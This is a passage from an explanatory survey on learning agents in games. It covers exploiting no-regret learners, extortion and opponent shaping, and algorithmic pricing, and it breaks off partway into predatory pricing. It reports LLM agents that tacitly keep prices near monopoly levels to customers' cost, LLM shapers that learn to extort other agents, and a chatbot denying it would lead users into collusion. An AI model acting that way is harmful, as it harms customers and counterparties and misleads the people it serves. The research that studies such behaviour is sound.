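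Later work found simpler ways to get this protection. *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions* (2024) showed that bidders who learn by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting their strategy a small step in the most profitable direction, can also resist a strategic seller. Zhao (2026), in *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*, found that resistance depends on how the bidder represents its strategy. For example, a bidder might bid 0 for the lowest 40% of its possible values, 0.5 for the next 35% and 1 for the top 25%. Any no-regret learner, even exponential weights, becomes resistant if it adjusts these percentages instead of learning a separate bid for each value.

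When all bidders do this, the seller's average revenue in the long run is at most that of Myerson's optimal auction, the most a seller can earn in a single round from fully rational bidders. This holds even if the seller changes the auction format every round, as long as a higher bid never reduces the chance of winning and a bid of zero costs nothing. The seller's possible excess per round over this limit also shrinks faster than in the original design, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds rather than one over the fourth root. Leaving constants aside, the excess after 10,000 rounds is a hundredth instead of a tenth.

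### The limit in other games

In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) extended the analysis from sales to any two-player game with a finite number of actions. They showed that an exploiter can secure nearly the Stackelberg value against a no-regret learner by committing to one strategy and repeating it, as long as none of the learner's actions is redundant. The exploiter adjusts the strategy slightly to make the reply it wants clearly the learner's best, so the learner can choose other replies in only a vanishing share of rounds.

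An exploiter can sometimes get more. In this game, adapted from theirs, the exploiter picks a row and the learner picks a column, and the exploiter's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The exploiter wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, and the exploiter loses 2. If it mixes Top and Bottom equally, the learner may play Right, but the exploiter's gains and losses then cancel out, so its Stackelberg value is 0.

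Against a mean-based learner, the exploiter can play Top for 50 rounds and then Bottom for 50. The learner's running totals develop as follows:

| After round | Left | Middle | Right | The learner then plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | −50 | 0 | Left |
| 55 | 0 | −45 | 0 | Right |
| 100 | −45 | 0 | 0 | (end) |

For the last 45 rounds, the learner plays Right while Middle's cumulative payoff catches up from far behind. The exploiter earns 2 in each of these rounds, or 0.9 per round over the whole game. The learner ends with a total of 0, and no fixed action would have earned it more, so it has no regret. It would also have earned 0 at the Stackelberg outcome, so it is no worse off by that comparison. However, it would have earned 45 more by playing Middle whenever it played Right, so its swap regret is 0.45 per round.

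A no-swap-regret learner avoids this trap. As Hartline explains, it keeps a separate record for each action, covering only the rounds in which it played that action. When it switches to Right, it starts a new record, in which Middle moves ahead by 1 every round. The learner soon switches to Middle, and the exploiter loses 2 per round. Deng and colleagues proved that in every game of this kind, such learners limit opponents to the Stackelberg value in the long run. They also proved that the same limit applies to any no-regret learner with only two actions. The buyer with a known value of 1 had only two actions, buying or not buying, so it never paid more than 1 per round on average.

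*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* proved the converse. For every learner without low swap regret, there is a game in which an opponent can beat its Stackelberg value by a margin that does not shrink over time.

Even a no-swap-regret learner can remain exploitable for a long time. Hartline gives a game in which the learner loses only a small amount ε by choosing the wrong action, while the exploiter gains 1. An average swap regret of *r* can then let the exploiter gain up to *r*/ε per round. If ε is 0.01 and the learner's swap regret has fallen to 0.005 per round, the exploiter can still earn up to 0.5 per round above its Stackelberg value of 0.

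### When being exploitable pays

Resisting exploitation is not always in the learner's interest. Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, study an employer who can pay a worker for success but cannot see how hard the worker tries. In their example, success is worth 1 to the employer, and the worker has three options:

| Worker's choice | Cost to the worker | Chance of success |
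|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0 | 0 |
| Some effort | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Full effort | 1/2 | 1 |

The best fixed contract earns the employer 1/3 per round. Against a mean-based worker, the employer can do better by paying slightly more than 2/3 for each success during the first half and nothing during the second. The worker makes full effort in the first half. When the pay stops, the worker's running total for full effort falls quickly, but its total for some effort falls slowly enough to stay above zero until the end. The worker therefore makes some effort throughout the second half for no pay. The employer averages 5/12 per round, a quarter more than under the best fixed contract, and the worker's total gain falls to about zero.

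In other contract problems, the same kind of scheme leaves both sides better off than the best fixed contract, and in some cases their gains have no upper limit. This is probably because the free work at the end makes it worthwhile for the employer to offer higher pay at the start. An employer would never make such an offer to a worker with no swap regret. Guruganesh and colleagues also find many cases in which the worker loses.

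It is therefore hard to name a single best learning rule. In *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) look for rules that can be excluded. One rule dominates another if it does at least as well against every opponent and clearly better against some. They find large classes of games in which some other rule dominates exponential weights and similar rules. Often that other rule isn't a no-swap-regret learner. No rule dominates a no-swap-regret learner, but the same is true of infinitely many other rules. All no-swap-regret learners, however they work, give an opponent the same set of long-run outcomes to choose from. The best rule depends on what the opponent will do, so choosing a rule is itself a game.

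### Private information and several learners

Swap regret is harder to define in auctions, bargaining and other games where players have private information or move several times, and researchers have proposed several versions for such games. The strongest prevented exploitation but seemed impractical to compute, while those that were easy to compute gave no clear protection. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version called profile swap regret. A learner in these games is safe from manipulation exactly when its profile swap regret vanishes, and the paper gives an efficient algorithm that achieves this. However, calculating a learner's profile swap regret from a record of play is computationally hard, so an outside auditor may find it difficult to check from the record alone whether the learner kept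 its guarantee.

That result covers two players, and many markets have more. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers an online marketplace where many sellers use learning agents and the platform's owner wants to take as much of their profit as possible. Even if every seller has no swap regret, the owner may be able to earn more by changing its behaviour over time than by any fixed policy. The sellers could prevent this by drawing their random choices from a shared secret source, which would in effect make them one player. But they may not trust each other, and regulators often restrict what competitors may share.

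Collina and colleagues designed learners that protect the group without a shared source, but these learners must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. They also proved that no fast method of doing this exists for general games unless Nash equilibria can themselves be computed quickly, which computer scientists doubt. An exploiter facing more than one learner also can't be sure of earning its Stackelberg value. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two no-regret learners in which the exploiter earns less.

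### What an exploiter needs to know

Exploitation requires information about the learner. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) shows that an exploiter cannot reliably steer a learner to the Stackelberg outcome if it doesn't know the learner's payoffs and knows only that the learner has no regret. The paper also shows that the exploiter can succeed if it knows enough about the learning rule to work out the payoffs from the learner's moves. The chain of offers doesn't require information about how much buyers value the item, but it does require the buyers to be mean-based.

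Steering also depends on how long the learner stays. If the first buyer had left after 50 rounds, the seller would have given away 50 items and gained nothing. Guruganesh and colleagues found that an employer's advantage over the best fixed contract shrinks sharply when it doesn't know how long the relationship will last. In principle, a learner could therefore protect itself by being unpredictable about when it will leave.

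A good plan can also be too hard to compute. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* proves that finding one is hard against every deterministic mean-based learner when the game is not zero-sum. *Planning Against Learning in Rank-1 Games* (2026) shows that the problem remains hard in rank-1 games, which are one step more complicated than zero-sum games, against a continuous-time version of exponential weights. These are worst-case results. In sales and simple contracts, a schedule with a few well-timed changes is enough.

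### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

A player can also exploit a learner without a schedule, by reacting to the learner's moves so that the learner does best by giving in. The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma that two players repeat indefinitely. In each round, each player either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

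As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* recounts, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that a player who remembers only the previous round can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs. These are called zero-determinant strategies. The extortionate ones make sure that whenever the opponent gains something above the mutual-defection payoff of 1, the extortioner gains a multiple of it. With an extortion factor of 3, the rule is

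extortioner's payoff − 1 = 3 × (opponent's payoff − 1).

One strategy that enforces this never cooperates right after the opponent defects. If both players cooperated in the last round, it cooperates with probability 9/13, and if only the opponent did, with probability 7/13. Against an opponent that always cooperates, it cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds in the long run. It gets 3 in each of those rounds and 5 in each of the other four, an average of about 3.73. The opponent gets 3 when both cooperate and nothing otherwise, an average of about 1.91.

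The opponent cannot do better than this, so a learner that looks only at its own payoff has good reason to cooperate fully. Compared with mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3, the extortioner gains 0.73 and its victim loses 1.09, so their combined payoff falls from 6 to about 5.64.

An extortioner depends on its victim giving in. With an extortion factor of 3, a victim that cooperates less and lowers its own payoff by 0.5 lowers the extortioner's by 1.5. When two such extortioners meet, each payoff must be three times as far above 1 as the other, which is possible only if both are 1. This weakness helps explain why, as *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* reports from earlier work, extortion does not take over evolving populations. *Outlearning extortioners* describes "unbending" strategies that use the same weakness. Against them, an extortioner trying to maximise its own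 payoff does best by offering a fair split.

People resist extortion less than one might expect when they know they are playing against a machine. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against extortionate or generous computer programs. Extortion earned more than generosity in long games when participants knew their opponent was a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. Once people had learned the game, they cooperated with extortionate programs about as often as with generous ones.

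### Learning how to shape a learner

Someone has to derive an extortionate strategy and fix it in advance. Machine-learning researchers have built agents that discover for themselves how to influence a learner, an approach they call opponent shaping.

Suppose a learner cooperates with probability *y* and keeps adjusting *y* in whichever direction raises its own average payoff. A shaper cooperates with probability *a* if the learner cooperated in the previous round, and never otherwise. The learner's average payoff is then

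1 − *y* + 4*ay* − *ay*².

If *a* is 1, the shaper plays tit-for-tat, copying the learner's last move. The learner's payoff rises from 1 when it never cooperates to 3 when it always does, so it learns to cooperate and both get 3. If *a* is 1/2, the learner's payoff still rises as it cooperates more, but only to 1.5, while the shaper gets 4. A shaper that always cooperated would teach the learner to defect. The same method can therefore produce mutual cooperation or exploit the learner, and a shaper that cares only about its own payoff prefers an *a* of 1/2 to tit-for-tat.

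*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced the first well-known shaping method, LOLA. An ordinary learner, which this research calls naive, changes its strategy to do better against its opponent's current strategy. LOLA adds a step of prediction:

1. It calculates how a naive opponent would change its strategy after the current round of play.
2. It calculates its own payoff against that changed opponent.
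3. It works out how a small change in its own strategy would alter the opponent's change, and moves in the direction that makes the final payoff highest.

In the example, an ordinary learner in the shaper's place would consider only the immediate loss from cooperating. LOLA would also consider the benefit of a higher *a*, which gives the opposing learner a stronger reason to cooperate. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) describes how two LOLA agents learn tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

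LOLA looks only one step ahead, and it requires its opponent's strategy, or an estimate of it, and an assumed learning rule. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) removed these limits with a method called M-FOS. It treats shaping as a larger game in which each move is the choice of a strategy for the whole next episode of the original game. The opponent then learns from that episode as usual, and M-FOS receives its own payoff from the episode as its reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning over many sequences of episodes favours choices that increase reward several episodes later, including some that reduce it early on. M-FOS doesn't need access to the opponent's learning rule because it learns from the rule's effects.

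*Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) notes that M-FOS commonly learns to exploit naive learners when it trains against them. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it playing tit-for-tat first, to get a naive learner to cooperate. But the result depends on the game. In the Coin Game, where players can pick up their own coins or take the other's, M-FOS led a naive partner to the outcome best for both.

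### When shapers meet

LOLA was designed for naive opponents, so two LOLA agents each wrongly treat the other as naive. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting itself. According to *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018), it can push both agents away from a good outcome that ordinary learners would have kept. That paper proposes a more cautious version of LOLA, while COLA looks for updates that remain consistent when both agents try to shape each other.

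M-FOS agents that train against each other settle into something close to tit-for-tat. Unlike the two extortioners stuck at 1 each, these agents can change their strategies. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), agents trained to take their opponents' learning into account first learned to extort naive learners. When two of these agents then met, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and they shifted from extortion to cooperation.

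Training groups that mixed naive and learning-aware agents reached cooperation, but groups made up only of learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. Playing against naive learners teaches a learning-aware agent that it can influence others, which leads it out of mutual defection and towards extortion. Playing against other learning-aware agents then leads it from extortion to cooperation. Without naive learners, the agents never learn that they can influence others. A market might therefore need naive learners for its learning-aware agents to exploit before those agents learn to cooperate.

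### Shaping LLM agents

An LLM agent may adapt to earlier events in a conversation even if nobody retrains it. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) suggests that this is enough to make an agent exploitable. Its agents, which were not full LLM agents, trained against a varied set of simple opponents and learned to work out during an episode whom they were facing and how best to respond. Adapting this quickly is useful against most opponents, but a new agent learned to exploit it to extort the first agents within an episode. When two such extortioners trained against each other, they became more cooperative.

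*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) tested whether one LLM agent could shape another that was also learning, using an adapted version of M-FOS called ShapeLLM. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma and other competitive games, the shaper learned to steer the other agent into behaviour that benefited the shaper. In cooperative games, shaping helped the agents coordinate. These are small games with a few clear actions, so the results don't show how well shaping would work in a long negotiation. In pricing simulations, LLM sellers have profited by undercutting slower learners.

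*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found that LLM agents trained together with ordinary reinforcement learning became greedy and earned low payoffs in every social dilemma it tested. To remedy this, the paper used a shaping method called Advantage Alignment. The method makes an agent more likely to take actions that help its opponent when recent play has gone better than expected for the agent, and less likely when it has gone worse. This form of reciprocity is meant to produce agents that cooperate but are hard to exploit.

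A company choosing an LLM agent would want to know beforehand how it reacts to an extortioner. *SODE* (2026) proposes two measures. The first is the difference between how often an agent cooperates with generous opponents and how often it cooperates with extortionate ones. The second is how much its cooperation drops after the opponent betrays it. If the first measure is near zero, the agent either cooperates with everyone, which makes it easy to exploit, or defects against everyone and misses the gains from cooperation.

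## Price competition between algorithms

When sellers use pricing algorithms that react to each other, the outcome affects customers as well as sellers. Goods become cheap if the algorithms keep undercutting each other, but algorithms that have learned not to undercut can keep prices high, even without exchanging messages.

### Undercutting down to cost

In the standard model of price competition, which goes back to Joseph Bertrand (1883), firms that sell identical goods set their prices at the same time, and customers buy from the cheapest. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) study a version with two sellers and a cost of 0.10 per unit. Customers buy 1,000 units per period if the price is at most 0.36, and sellers choose from 21 prices in steps of 0.013.

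If both sellers charge 0.36, each sells 500 units and earns 130. If one charges 0.347 instead, it sells all 1,000 units and earns 247. The other can then undercut it, and so on until the price is 0.126, two steps above cost. Each seller earns 13 there and would still earn 13 after a further cut, so neither gains by undercutting again. Prices of 0.100, 0.113 and 0.126 are the one-round Nash equilibria of this market. Economists call any price above the equilibrium supracompetitive.

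This equilibrium is good for customers. The 1,000 units create a surplus of 260 per period whatever the price. Sellers take all of it at a price of 0.36, while customers keep 90% of it at 0.126. When the goods differ, a seller that charges more than its rival still keeps some customers, so the equilibrium price is well above cost. In the usual version of that market, the cost is 1 and the equilibrium price is about 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.93. The monopoly price also lowers total welfare by 13.7%, because some customers stop buying.

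Real firms often charge far more than cost, contrary to Bertrand's model, and this mismatch is known as the Bertrand paradox. *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (Maiti, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions several explanations, including limited capacity and customers who don't know every price. Another is that firms compete repeatedly. If two sellers both charge 0.36, each earns 130 a period. If one undercuts by a step, it earns an extra 117 in that period. But if the other responds with a price war at 0.113, each earns only 6.5 a period. One period of this costs the undercutter 123.5, more than it gained, so two patient sellers who expect such a response have reason to leave their prices alone.

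### Q-learning and punishment

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that algorithms can discover this pattern by themselves. Its simulated sellers used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. After every round, the algorithm moves its estimate for the price it just charged towards that round's profit plus the value it expects from the resulting situation. A price cut that raises profit today but starts a price war can therefore end up with a low value.

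The sellers consistently learned to charge prices above the competitive level. When one cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and both then gradually returned to high prices. The result held when costs or demand differed between sellers, when there were more than two, and under various forms of uncertainty.

The result was less robust to changes in the design of the algorithms. Bichler and colleagues cite later studies in which the outcome depended on how much the sellers experimented, how their designers tuned them and whether both used the same algorithm. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, cite work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, who found that giving Q-learning sellers the information that lower prices increase sales could change the outcome substantially. Q-learning also needs long and costly training, and competitors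 can easily exploit it, so it was unclear whether firms would ever use it to set prices.

### Language models that avoid price wars

LLM agents need no such training. Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 agents sell differentiated products for 300 periods in the same kind of market Calvano and colleagues used. Each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, and could leave itself notes for its next decision. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or revealing that the competitor was also a program. The agents couldn't send messages, which language models in another simulation have used to form a cartel.

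The researchers compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs each. In the first, they told the agent not to do anything that would undermine profitability. In the second, they reminded it that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher under the first, and the sellers' combined profit came close to a monopolist's. Some agents charged more than a monopolist would. The main results also held with GPT-5.2, a far more capable model, so the high prices were not a mistake that only weaker models make.

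The agents sometimes warned of price wars in their notes. To test whether this concern affected prices, the researchers rewound the runs to early periods and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The next price rose by about 5% of the gap between cost and the monopoly price. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about as much. Both changes also erased the agent's other notes, but that alone would not move prices in opposite directions.

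The agents retaliated only mildly. Under the first set of instructions, a rival's price cut of 1.00 was followed by a cut of about 0.10 in the next period and about 0.20 in total, including the fading response in later periods. Under the second set, the total was about 0.03. These responses are probably too small to make undercutting unprofitable, so the expectation of a price war seems to have mattered more than any punishment the agents carried out.

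A merchant is unlikely to find this out by asking the model. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a user into colluding with other sellers, and the reply was no.

### Ten million periods of standard learners

Bichler and colleagues tested how ordinary learning algorithms behave in the market for identical goods by matching seven of them with each other and with copies of themselves. They ran each of the 28 pairings ten times, for ten million periods each time. Exp3 (a no-regret learner), BM-RM (designed to have no swap regret) and UCB (described below) learned only from their own profits. The fourth algorithm, PPO, is a widely used reinforcement-learning method. The other three were full-information learners, which use the rival's price to calculate what each of the 21 prices would have earned.

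In 25 of the 28 pairings, the final price was in the competitive range of 0.126 or less, but getting there could take a long time. Two full-information learners needed at most 10,000 periods, and pairings with only one typically needed about 50,000. Pairings with none took a median of about 640,000 periods, or 73 years for a shop that changes its prices every hour.

The clearest exception was UCB playing against itself. UCB (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus to each price's average profit, larger for prices it has rarely tried, and picks the price with the highest total. Two copies ended up at 0.343, close to the ceiling, although either could have nearly doubled its profit by undercutting. UCB guarantees low regret only when payoffs vary randomly around fixed averages, and they don't when the rival is also learning. The copies probably stayed high because they tried out prices in step.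 If two sellers always charge the same price, each finds that higher prices earn more, and neither learns what undercutting would earn.

The other two exceptions involved PPO, which ended at 0.166 against UCB and at 0.219 against weighted fictitious play. Weighted fictitious play always picks the best reply to the rival's recent prices, so PPO may have learned to steer it. Maximising long-run reward, as PPO and Q-learning both do, isn't enough by itself to keep prices high, since PPO reached competitive prices in its other five pairings.

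### Low regret at high prices

Maiti and colleagues proved that two sellers with no ordinary regret can sustain high prices, whereas two sellers with no swap regret cannot. A small example shows why. Two shops sell the same item to ten customers a day and choose a markup over cost of $1 to $10, in whole dollars. Suppose both charge $4 on the first day, $6 on the second and $10 on the third, and then start again. They split the customers, so each earns $20, $30 and $50, or $100 over three days. This is what one shop would have earned by charging a fixed markup while the other kept to the cycle:

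| Fixed markup | $3 | $4 | $5 | $6 | $7 | $8 | $9 | $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit over three days | $90 | $100 | $100 | $90 | $70 | $80 | $90 | $50 |

Markups of $1 and $2 earn even less. No single markup earns more than $100 over the three days, so neither shop has any regret, even though customers pay an average markup of $6.67 and the one-round equilibrium is at most $2. But if one shop had charged $9 whenever it charged $10, it would have earned $90 that day instead of $50. Charging $5 instead of $6 would have added another $20, and charging $3 instead of $4 another $10, so its swap regret is $70 every three days.

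The same reasoning rules out high prices for any pair of no-swap-regret learners. When a seller charges the highest price that either still uses regularly, its rival charges the same or less. The seller therefore gets at most half the customers, and would have earned more at some lower price. So both sellers must give up the highest price, then the next highest, until their prices are close to cost. In the market of Bichler and colleagues, each seller then earns at most 13 per period, compared with 130 if they shared the monopoly profit.

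Maiti and colleagues calculate that, for several common types of demand, sellers with no ordinary regret can each earn up to about 37% of the monopoly profit. A typical no-regret learner may earn much less. Exp3 reached competitive prices when it played against itself, and Maiti and colleagues cite an earlier result that mean-based learners drive prices down.

The number of sellers using the stricter kind of learner also matters. With two sellers, one no-swap-regret learner isn't always enough to force prices down, because it can settle at high prices with a rival that has only low ordinary regret. The guarantee that limits how much a rival can take from a no-swap-regret learner therefore doesn't, on its own, protect that learner's customers. With three or more sellers, two no-swap-regret learners are enough to force prices down. Adding sellers helps even when none of them uses the stricter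 kind, since the most that no-regret learners can earn together shrinks exponentially with the number of sellers and is negligible beyond five.

When two sellers with different costs both use no-swap-regret learning, the high-cost seller makes no profit, but the theory doesn't determine how low the price will go. In simulations with costs of 0 and 1, the most common price was about 0.8. It was lower when the low-cost seller learned faster, and higher when the high-cost seller learned faster.

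### Two ways to set up the same model

Bichler and colleagues then tested LLM agents in two set-ups, mostly with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The single-price agent, based on the one in Fish and colleagues' experiments, posts a price every period. It reads a raw list of the last 100 periods, normally including the rival's prices. The distribution agent decides only every 25 or 50 periods, which is much cheaper. It reads a summary of how much it sold and earned at each price, usually without the rival's prices, and assigns a probability to each of the 21 possible prices. A program then draws its prices from these probabilities until the next decision.

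In the market for identical goods, two single-price agents charged 0.322 on average, which left customers with 15% of the surplus. Two distribution agents charged 0.113, and customers kept 95%.

To find the cause of this difference, the researchers started from the single-price agent and changed one or more features at a time, running each variant five times in the market for differentiated goods. In the table, a price level of 0 is the one-round equilibrium price and 1 is the monopoly price.

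| Change to the single-price agent | Price level | Loss of total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 12.9% |
| Issues a distribution | 1.07 | 15.2% |
| Rival's prices hidden | 0.56 | 6.1% |
| History summarised | 0.53 | 5.1% |
| History summarised and rival's prices hidden | 0.31 | 2.5% |
| Both of these, with a distribution every 50 periods | 0.14 | 0.8% |

What the agents could see mattered far more than whether they issued a price or a distribution, and it also affected what they wrote about. At least 96% of their notes discussed the rival, for example how it might react to a price cut, when they had raw histories and visible prices, compared with at most 6% when they had summaries and hidden prices. The size of each effect is uncertain because runs with the same settings could differ widely, for instance from about 0.25 to 0.93 when only the rival's prices were hidden. A platform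 could in principle use this finding by giving sellers only summarised data, but in other pairings, hiding prices from an agent did not make the market competitive.

### Profiting from slow learners

The distribution agent earned 71–72% of the sellers' combined profit over 2,000 periods against Exp3, BM-RM, PPO and UCB, usually by charging less. These standard learners were still experimenting with prices well above cost, so the agent could undercut them without resorting to predatory pricing, which means selling at a loss to drive rivals out. Customers kept 72–84% of the surplus towards the end of these runs.

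The agent had an advantage because it treated prices as ordered, which has little to do with language. If a price of 0.20 sells all 1,000 units, any lower price would have sold them too, and if it sells nothing, a higher price would also have failed. Exp3 and UCB treat the 21 prices as unrelated options and learn only about the one they have charged. Bichler and colleagues reproduced most of the agent's behaviour with a simple rule that any firm could program without a language model. The rule mostly keeps to recent prices, favours those that have lately been profitable and is biased against raising the price.

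The single-price agent earned 63% of the profit in a 300-period run against Exp3. Its advantage shrank or disappeared against full-information learners, which can evaluate all 21 prices after every period. One of them, coin betting, stayed one or two steps below the agent's high prices and took 71% of the profit. After about 200 periods, the agent stopped setting high prices, and both prices fell to about 0.19. Weighted fictitious play also earned more than the agent. Against a third full-information learner, the agent earned 75% of the profit, but mostly at prices so close to cost that there was little profit to share. Each of these results comes from a single run. In five runs against that third learner in the market for differentiated goods, prices moved almost exactly to the one-round equilibrium.

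### Anchor-and-harvest

When the two kinds of LLM agent compete, one can keep prices high while the other profits from undercutting it, a pattern Bichler and colleagues call anchor-and-harvest. In one run, both agents updated every period and could see each other's prices. After about 45 periods of low prices, both moved to the top of the range. The single-price agent then stayed at 0.36. The distribution agent matched that price about two thirds of the time and otherwise charged one step less, which won it every customer. It earned 66% of the profit, and customers kept 2% of the surplus.

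When the distribution agent couldn't see its rival's prices, prices moved in cycles. The single-price agent repeatedly returned to a high price, the distribution agent followed at a lower one, and the single-price agent occasionally undercut it to win back customers. The average price fell to 0.26, which left customers 39% of the surplus, and the distribution agent's share of the profit rose to 71%.

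The agent that holds the high price may have good reason to put up with this. Combining the run with visible prices with the earlier matches between equals gives these approximate profits per period, with the first seller's listed first:

| | Second seller: single prices | Second seller: distributions |
|---|---|---|
| First seller: single prices | 111, 111 | 87, 169 |
| First seller: distributions | 169, 87 | 6.5, 6.5 |

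The single-price agent earns less than it would against a copy of itself, so the other agent exploits it. But it still earns 87, far more than the 6.5 it would earn if it also switched to distributions. Unlike the buyer and seller in the trade worth 40, the two firms don't both gain by making the same upgrade. Each would rather undercut the other, but if the other is already undercutting, it earns more by holding the high price than by undercutting too. If firms chose their software this way, they could end up with different systems and high prices. The comparison is rough, because the distribution agents in the bottom right cell updated less often and could not see each other's prices.

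It is hard to predict which agent will profit. When two single-price agents competed, one with a raw history and the other with a summary, the one with the summary earned 86% of the profit. After the researchers replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and turned on its reasoning, the agent with the raw history earned 96%. Adding sellers also had no consistent effect. Prices in mixed markets of three agents fell to competitive levels, but four single-price agents all settled at 0.36. Each of these results comes from a single run.

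### Sellers that reprice at different speeds

Prices can also rise without any threat of punishment if one seller can change them more often than the other. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, model firms that differ in speed and use simple rules for responding to rivals' prices. Suppose two shops sell similar but not identical goods. Each shop's daily sales are

84 − 3 × its own markup + 2 × the other shop's markup.

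If both sellers set their prices at the same time, each charges a markup of 21, sells 63 units and earns 1,323. A seller that raised its markup to 24 while the other stayed at 21 would earn only 1,296.

Now suppose one shop sets its price in the morning and the other can respond immediately. The fast shop's best response is always a markup of 14 plus a third of the slow shop's. If the slow shop charges 24, the fast one therefore charges 22, and the higher price becomes worthwhile:

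| | Markup | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both shops at equal speed | 21 | 63 | 1,323 |
| Slow shop | 24 | 56 | 1,344 |
| Fast shop | 22 | 66 | 1,452 |

Both shops charge more and earn more. The fast shop's quick response allows the slow shop to raise its price, although the fast shop may look like the one keeping the market competitive because it charges less. The slow shop also has no reason to catch up, because its profit would fall if it became equally fast and both went back to 21. Unequal speed therefore need not start an arms race here. The example depends on the goods being different. If they were identical, the fast shop could undercut the slow one slightly and take all the customers.

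In a letter to the UK's competition authority, MacKay and Brown reported the same price pattern among the five large American online retailers they studied. Some updated prices weekly, some daily and some within an hour. The faster retailers reacted to price changes by slower rivals and had substantially lower prices. This fits the model, but it does not by itself show that the slower retailers would have charged less without faster rivals.

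### German petrol stations

There is less evidence on what happens when real firms adopt pricing software. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang, in which markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. But these firms may differ from others in many ways. Retail petrol allows a closer comparison because the product is nearly the same everywhere and most competition is local.

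Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but there is no public record of which stations bought it. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used detailed price data to infer which ones did. They looked for sudden, lasting changes in the features of a station's pricing that such software should affect. Most of the changes they found came around the time the software was introduced.

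A station that expects its margins to change may be more likely to adopt a pricing algorithm. The researchers therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations. A decision made for a whole brand affects each station but should depend less on conditions at any one of them.

In the 2020 version of the study, Assad and colleagues found that adopting the software raised margins only at stations with local competitors. If the software had only helped stations understand their customers better, stations without competitors should have gained too. The study also found that in areas with two stations, average margins did not change when one adopted the software but rose 28% when both did.

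This pattern fits better with two algorithms that have each learned not to undercut the other. It doesn't fit the example of the fast and slow shop, where one fast seller is enough to raise prices. But price data can't show how the software worked, and the findings depend on correctly identifying which stations used it.

### What kind of sophistication raises prices

More sophisticated pricing software can raise or lower prices, depending on what it is good at. Software that quickly works out what each price would have earned tends to lower prices, because it soon finds every profitable undercut. Software that anticipates a rival's response tends to raise them, because it may predict that an undercut will not stay profitable for long. The model's general ability seems to matter less. With Gemini 3 Flash, customers kept between 15% and 95% of the surplus in matches between equals, depending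 on the set-up.

Prices depend just as much on the rival's software. A single full-information learner could bring down the prices of an LLM agent that kept them high against copies of itself. In Germany, margins rose only where both stations had adopted pricing software. Testing a pricing system alone, or only against copies of itself, can therefore be misleading about its effect on prices.

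## Whether an early lead grows

An early lead compounds only if winning now makes the leader stronger later, or its rivals weaker. The price gaps in Project Deal show an advantage that did not compound, since nothing an Opus agent won in one deal helped it in the next. To pull further ahead, a leader has to gain something its rivals can't simply buy. It might drive them out of the market and keep their customers, or collect data that improve its product.

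### Pricing rivals out

A firm engages in predatory pricing when it gives up some profit to charge prices its rivals cannot survive, even if it never sells at a loss. The strategy pays only if the firm can later recover the lost profit by charging more. Scholars have long disputed whether that happens in practice, and US courts have been sceptical. In *Algorithmic Predation* (2025), Pieroth, Petersen and Bichler tested whether learning agents would discover the strategy by themselves.

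Three firms compete for four rounds. Each starts with a demand of 1, and a firm with demand *D* that charges *p* sells *D* − *p* units. Its demand for the next round rises by the amount its price is below the average, or falls by the amount its price is above it, so customers drift towards cheaper firms instead of all switching at once. Two of the firms have a cost of 0.8 per unit, and the researchers varied the third firm's cost from 0.42 to 0.95. No firm can charge less than its cost. A firm leaves for good when its demand drops below its cost, because no customer would then pay enough to cover it. The surviving firms take over its customers.

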